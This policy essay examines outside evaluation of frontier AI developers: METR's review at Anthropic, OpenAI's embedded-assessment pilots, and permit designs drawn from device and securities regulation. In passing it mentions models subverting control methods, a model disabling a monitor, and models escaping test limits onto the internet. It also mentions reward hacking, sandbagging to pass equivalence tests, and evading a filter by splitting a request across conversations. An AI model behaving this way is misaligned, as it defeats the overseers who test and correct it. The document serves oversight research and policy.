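METR's longest assessment was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

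METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index of test scores gave a speedup factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges extend above and below Anthropic's threshold of two, so the index alone can't establish whether the company has crossed it.

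The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the threshold as applying to total progress and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

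METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

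These reviews have had a modest visible effect on what Anthropic says. METR expected the company to correct its claim about the survey, and removed that objection from an updated version of its review. Anthropic's statement about the threshold also became more cautious between August and November, but its models had improved in the meantime, and securities law gave it another reason to be careful. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, which gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model, so the reviews don't show how a company would respond if evaluators concluded that a model was unsafe.

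### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which have different tasks.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Its team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal them.

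METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the terms. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access and can test versions of the model from different points in training. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

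Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch problems such as deception and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). A developer may cite such tests as evidence in a safety case. Transluce will also see OpenAI's safety case documents.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The work may make the models safer, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

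| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By agreement with OpenAI | By agreement with OpenAI, which must approve each staff member | By agreement with Anthropic |
| Payment | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace | None, but Anthropic gave free use of its models |
| Duration | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December | Eleven weeks, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people |
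| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | Internal data on progress and AI use, and the private risk report |
| Contact with staff | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | No interviews among the announced terms | About 15 interviews |
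| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Disputes | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | METR may disclose redactions and whether they affected its findings |

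Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although such models were behind the July break-in. If it finds a serious problem in one of them, the board committee will get the full findings, but the public won't. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

### Is this employee-level access?

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack.

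Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but said they did not meet Altman's pledge. He reported that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

The rules on contact with staff could significantly limit what Apollo learns and publishes. Suppose an engineer who isn't on Apollo's pre-approved list knows that a model once disabled a monitor, and emails Apollo about it. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter in any depth, and an engineer who foresees this may never write. If a pre-approved colleague tells Apollo the same thing, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so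 and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower scope could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Nightingale's researchers also said the limits might prevent a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be of little use to a regulator, though a developer might still cite the pilot as evidence of openness.

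OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Security and confidentiality are real concerns. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working in a company's offices may accidentally see trade secrets, and that companies fear legal or reputational damage from what evaluators find. OpenAI says it vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a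 delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit.

These concerns justify some restrictions better than others. Internal messages contain many secrets unrelated to safety, so there is a case for keeping evaluators out of most of them. There seems to be less reason to require a vetted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement to get permission before hearing from a worried engineer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and give a specific reason for each refusal. They also want continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

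### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the dismissed safety researchers, of sharing information with METR. The three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak openly. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sides with the three in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and argues that the dismissals expose the danger of letting companies police themselves.

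Enforcing a legitimate confidentiality rule can still frighten people who have something important to report. Employees are unlikely to know exactly what they can tell an evaluator without it counting as a leak, so the safest choice for them is to say nothing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An employee who reports the same danger to a private evaluator such as METR may have less protection.

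### What government institutes can examine

Government testers sometimes see more of a model than customers do. OpenAI disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had run hacking tests on its models in a simulated network, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI also reported that models had reached the public internet during outside hacking evaluations, including the institute's, and gone beyond the tests' intended limits.

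The institute can run such tests only with the developer's agreement.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and has also worked through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Government staff with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which METR and Apollo generally can't do. But officials can't compel a developer to share a model under a voluntary agreement, whereas the European Commission can demand access under the AI Act.

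## Which device and securities rules would work for AI permits?

Outside evaluators see only what an AI developer agrees to show them. A permit law could change that by requiring developers to accept the regulator's terms before releasing a model. Lawmakers could borrow those terms from nine designs that other regulators have tried.

### Signatures, records and inspections

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required top executives to vouch for the process behind their company's reports, though its effect on fraud is hard to separate from that of the other reforms of 2002. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers name an officer accountable for their safety framework and certify each year that they followed it, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But a company can easily follow a vague framework. For a permit, the executive should certify the application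 itself, and certify that staff searched for every relevant test, including abandoned ones. This would deter fabrication and selective reporting but do little about honest mistakes. A company could also defeat the requirement by choosing a signer who is unable to check the application.

FDA statisticians can use raw data to redo a company's analysis, and comparing submissions exposed laboratories that had copied results. For an AI permit, the raw data would be every transcript, every grade and a log of every test run. A reviewer could then find harmful replies that an automated grader had counted as refusals. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the exceptions for security and trade secrets in a federal blueprint OpenAI published in June could cover almost anything. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone have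 the power to settle disputes over redactions. Even then, a developer could run its most embarrassing tests outside the logged system.

An unannounced inspection found failures at Theranos that an earlier inspection had missed. An AI company has no production line to watch, and its staff can change a filter's settings in seconds. Inspectors would need to log in without notice, compare the model on sale with the permitted one, read logs that nobody can alter, and question staff in private. If they rely on the company to find records, they may get a selective list, as the FDA did from EndoVascular.

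### Auditors and repeated tests

In Gujarat, assigning pollution auditors at random, paying them centrally, back-checking their readings and giving them bonuses for accuracy together cut false readings by about 80%. Anthropic suggests a similar system for AI, in which a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

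High pay at AI companies could undermine independent evaluation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply to join them. The industry has billions of dollars in revenue and could afford to match entry-level pay for 100 evaluators, which would total about $40 million a year, but top engineers get offers many times higher. A mandatory waiting period between auditing a company and working for it, which Anthropic also proposes, would reduce the temptation but might discourage good candidates.

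Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so good testing standards alone don't remove the conflict of interest.

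Back-checks can catch honest mistakes as well as lies if the second team uses a different method. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that accredited auditors do most of the checking, while the regulator audits the highest-risk systems or steps in when reports contain suspicious discrepancies. A careful liar would avoid such discrepancies, so the regulator should also check some tests chosen at random. Back-checks fail if the model recognises both the original test and the repeat. Repeating experiments with human volunteers can also take weeks.

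### Tips, incident reports and public records

Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where the law often rewards them, than elsewhere. A similar reward program for AI would need large penalties to fund its awards. Even 30% of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000, less than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs that Karpf describes. Contractors should qualify for awards too, since they run many of the tests. Anthropic's framework would protect contractors who report concerns and ban contracts that restrict such reports, but it doesn't mention awards.

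Incident reports revealed the fault in duodenoscopes that honestly prepared paperwork had not. For AI, the EU's code of practice sets deadlines as short as two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, while Anthropic proposes 15 days for critical safety incidents. A reporting rule also has to define an incident, and Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, it is still not settled which attacks must be reported. A larger problem is that people who misuse a model won't report it, and the developer may never notice the misuse.

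Public disclosure works best when outsiders can check a claim against something they can see. Anyone could have checked Stoll's forged letters against the FDA's list of cleared devices. An AI regulator could publish a similar register of permits, with a digital fingerprint for each permitted model and a summary of its tests. Anthropic proposes a demanding standard for public risk reports, under which readers should reach a similar overall conclusion to someone with all the developer's information. Redactions could prevent a report from meeting that standard, but some are necessary because a detailed account of how testers got past a filter would help attackers.

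### Suspending a permit

The FDA's power to stop reviewing a dishonest company's applications can cost the company more than a fine would. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that control over market entry gives drug companies a strong reason to comply, while rich technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. That incentive is probably at least as strong for AI developers, whose models go out of date within months.

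An AI version should cover all the developer's pending applications, not just the model with the false claim. The main obstacle is that officials will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and government offices rely on. They could instead freeze new releases and let customers keep an older model that nobody has reason to doubt.

No design on its own deals with every kind of false claim.

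| Design | Fabricated evidence | Selective reporting | Overreaching conclusion | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's certification | Deters | Deters | Little effect | Little effect |
| Raw data | Often exposes | Exposes if the log is complete | Exposes | Exposes grading errors |
| Unannounced inspection | Often exposes | Often exposes | Little effect | Sometimes exposes |
| Assigned auditors | Can expose | Can expose | Exposes | Sometimes exposes |
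| Back-checks | Expose | Expose lucky passes | Little effect | Expose if the method differs |
| Whistleblower awards | Can expose | Can expose | Sometimes expose | Only if someone suspects it |
| Incident reports | Sometimes expose | Sometimes expose | Sometimes expose | Can expose, but often after harm |
| Public disclosure | Sometimes exposes | Little effect | Exposes if detailed | Sometimes exposes |
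| Suspension | Deters | Deters | Little effect | Limits the damage |

### Could a new model get a permit because it resembles an old one?

Most medical devices that need review reach the American market by comparison with an older device. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows a similar comparison for AI. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions are met. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk.

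In some ways this is stricter than 510(k) clearance. A device company can cite a competitor's product that it has never examined closely, but an AI developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The reference must also have been through a full risk assessment, which seems to rule out long chains of comparisons. Without that rule, small changes could add up, as they did with surgical mesh. If each model were 5% more capable than the last, the tenth successor would be 63% more capable than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

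The exception is that a model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. American law treated devices from before May 1976 similarly. The exception matters less for AI, because a model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is now far from the frontier.

The main danger is that a new model matches its predecessor on every quick test but has new abilities the tests don't measure, such as working through a long hacking task without help. A model could also qualify by underperforming, since a low score counts in its favour. A reference model that was safe when the developer assessed it may no longer be safe if attackers have since learned to get past its filter.

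Equivalence therefore suits a smaller or cheaper version of a permitted model, but not a more capable successor. The regulator should still compare the new version with the original and retest its safeguards. The code gives developers six months to act when a reference model loses its status. A permit system should respond faster, because medical devices cleared as equivalent to recalled devices were much more likely to be recalled themselves.

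### An invented application, from filing to renewal

Suppose the developer whose filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons now needs a permit for its next model. The early steps follow *Certified Safe*, which adapts the process American regulators use to approve new types of aircraft.

In March, before training starts, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage and its security against theft. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on what the model must achieve and register 45 tests, with a pass mark for each. The filter must block 99% of harmful requests, including ones in the past tense and in rare languages. The developer can run other tests, but it has to log them.

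In September the developer files its safety case, the results of all 45 tests, the raw transcripts and the log. The chief executive and the head of safety certify that the application is true and that staff searched for tests missing from the log. An auditor, whom the regulator picked at random, interviews staff and makes one unannounced visit.

The regulator repeats the five tests that matter most to the safety case, along with eight chosen at random from the other 40. If the developer fabricated one of those 40 results, the regulator would have a 20% chance of picking it. With four fabricated results, the chance of picking at least one would be 61%.

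For the main filter test, the regulator writes 1,000 new requests and decides beforehand that the result will count as a mismatch if the filter misses 17 or more. A filter that really blocks 99% of such requests has about a 3% chance of failing this test. One that blocks 98% has about a 78% chance of failing, and one that blocks 70% is almost certain to fail. The developer's filter misses 12, so it passes.

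In one of the eight randomly chosen tests, the developer reported that the filter blocked 99% of requests in rare languages, but people who read those languages find that it blocked 91%, because the automated grader had misread the replies. Nobody lied, so the regulator imposes no penalty, but the developer has to repair the filter and repeat the test.

In November the regulator issues a six-month permit that specifies the model, its safeguards and its permitted uses. A public summary lists the tests, the mismatch and the subject of each redaction. The developer must report serious incidents within two days and any reliable way past the filter within three. It can update the filter under a plan agreed in advance, but substantial further training requires a new application. In May, the developer reports what has changed, repeats the main tests against newer attacks and renews the permit.

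The following September, an engineer tells the regulator that, shortly before the original filing, a team had tried spreading one harmful request over several conversations. The filter missed 40% of these attempts. The team had used an unlogged system, so the executives' statement that the log was complete was false.

The regulator secures the records and tries the method that day. The method works, so the regulator suspends the model's biology functions until the developer fixes the filter, without waiting to learn who was at fault. It then investigates what the executives knew. If they searched properly but the team hid the test from them, the company corrects the record, and any penalty falls mainly on those who hid it. If the search was careless, the company pays a civil penalty. If the executives knew, the company faces a penalty tied to its revenue, and the regulator sends the file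 to prosecutors and stops reviewing any of the company's applications until outsiders have checked them. The engineer receives a share of any large penalty. The November renewal depends on the outcome.

This system would have caught the mistake within weeks, but it took a year to catch the omission and did so only because someone spoke up. Registration makes it harder to hide a test, but a team can still run one privately.

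### Where the comparison with devices and securities is weak

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators can usually observe testing, because a company has to register a drug before trying it on people and hospitals take part in the trials. An AI developer can run a test in minutes without involving outsiders. The best substitute for outside observation is an automatic log of what the developer's computers run, which an inspector can compare with the developer's computing records.

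Drug regulators also know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and scientists have good statistics on liver damage. AI has no comparable list of likely harms or agreed measure of safety. Khan points out that two of the four risks in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measurement. Ayobami proposes that regulators set common thresholds, as the US Federal Reserve did for banks after the financial crisis. The Fed gave every bank the same economic scenarios but let each use its own model to estimate its losses. This could work for biology and hacking, where testers can at least describe the harmful tasks, but a common test for loss of control might only lead every developer to make the same mistake.

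Frontier models also change too fast for an annual review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than individual models. It notes that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little computing power to be covered by a California bill of the time. A regulator could do both, inspecting the company continuously and issuing permits for particular releases.

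Unlike a medical device at the design stage, an AI model can do harm before it is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) therefore suggests that developers may need a licence to develop a model as well as one to release it. The development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The regulator could also test the model at set points during training.

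Inspecting a frontier model creates a security risk, because a stolen copy would be extremely valuable and each person given access could leak the model. The simplest remedy is for inspectors to work on the developer's premises without ever taking a copy away. Anthropic wants evaluators to meet security standards that match the sensitivity of their access.

Lorica warns that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand AI systems. The small number of developers helps. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies and thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval systems may even depend on an industry having few companies, because regulators can keep track of them. But when there are few companies, each refusal affects a large part of the market, so regulators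 will face intense pressure to approve.

### The case against permits

Delay is the most direct drawback of a review. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost a developer about $411 million, so a 90-day review would cost it about $1.2 billion. Users also lose access to the model during the delay, including security teams that could have used it to find flaws before attackers did. OpenAI's blueprint limits the delay by letting a developer release its model if the government misses a deadline, and the government can't block the release anyway. Khan observes that such a review binds developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. A deadline that ends in automatic approval also gives a developer a reason to file late and answer questions slowly. It would be better to pause the deadline while the developer owes the regulator an answer.

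Permits could also entrench the largest companies. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Fees proportional to revenue would reduce the financial burden, but a new company would still have no record with the regulator and less experience writing safety cases. Many people also distrust proposals from the industry. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were received coolly outside the company.

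Officials might misuse the power to refuse permits. In 2026 the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic shut the models down because it found the order so hard to apply, and Fable took weeks to return. The libertarian Cato Institute complains that outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval of AI but concedes that a process set by Congress, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would be better than this informal one. The episode is therefore a better argument for clear rules than against permits.

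Anthropic's framework offers ways to limit an agency's power. One option would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, rather than on its own view of the danger. This would prevent some abuse, but the agency could not act on a risk that government scientists had spotted if the developer and the evaluator had both missed it.

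Developers might also move abroad. Those selling to American customers would still need a sales permit, just as foreign device makers need FDA clearance. A permit requirement for training would be easier to avoid, and customers could still download models that foreign companies publish freely. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A short review would hold developers back much less than a pause, but several slow reviews a year could start to have a similar effect.

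### Disclosure and liability instead

The main alternative is to let developers release models without permission, require them to publish what they know, and punish them for lying or causing harm. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes Anthropic's earlier proposal for the disclosure part, in which developers would publish their safety frameworks and test summaries, and attorneys general could seek penalties for false statements. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous releases.

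Disclosure with liability avoids delay, leaves technical decisions to the people who know most, and spares regulators from judging safety cases that nobody yet knows how to write well. It also avoids the false confidence that a permit based on weak tests may give the public, because publishing a report doesn't imply official approval. Existing agencies could do some of the work, and Karpf notes that the FTC could enforce the law more aggressively.

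Liability works only if someone can trace the harm and the developer can pay. Lorica says it is hard to separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Insurers could in theory charge reckless developers more, but they have little historical data to set prices.

Whether to require a permit depends more on how bad the worst outcome is than on how accurate the regulator's tests are. Suppose 10 of 100 applications are for unsafe models, and the tests stop half of them but also wrongly hold up a tenth of the 90 safe ones. Stopping five unsafe models and delaying nine safe ones is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than 1.8 times as much damage as delaying a safe one. Even these mediocre tests would easily justify requiring a permit for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not for one whose worst likely failure is bad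 tax advice. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where other rules seem inadequate.

Governments can also combine permits with liability, as they do for drugs. Anthropic's framework would not let a developer use compliance with federal rules as a defense against state lawsuits. American courts, by contrast, have blocked many lawsuits over medical devices with premarket approval. Similar protection for AI developers would remove a source of pressure on them when the regulator was most likely to have made a mistake, because AI approvals would rest on much weaker tests.
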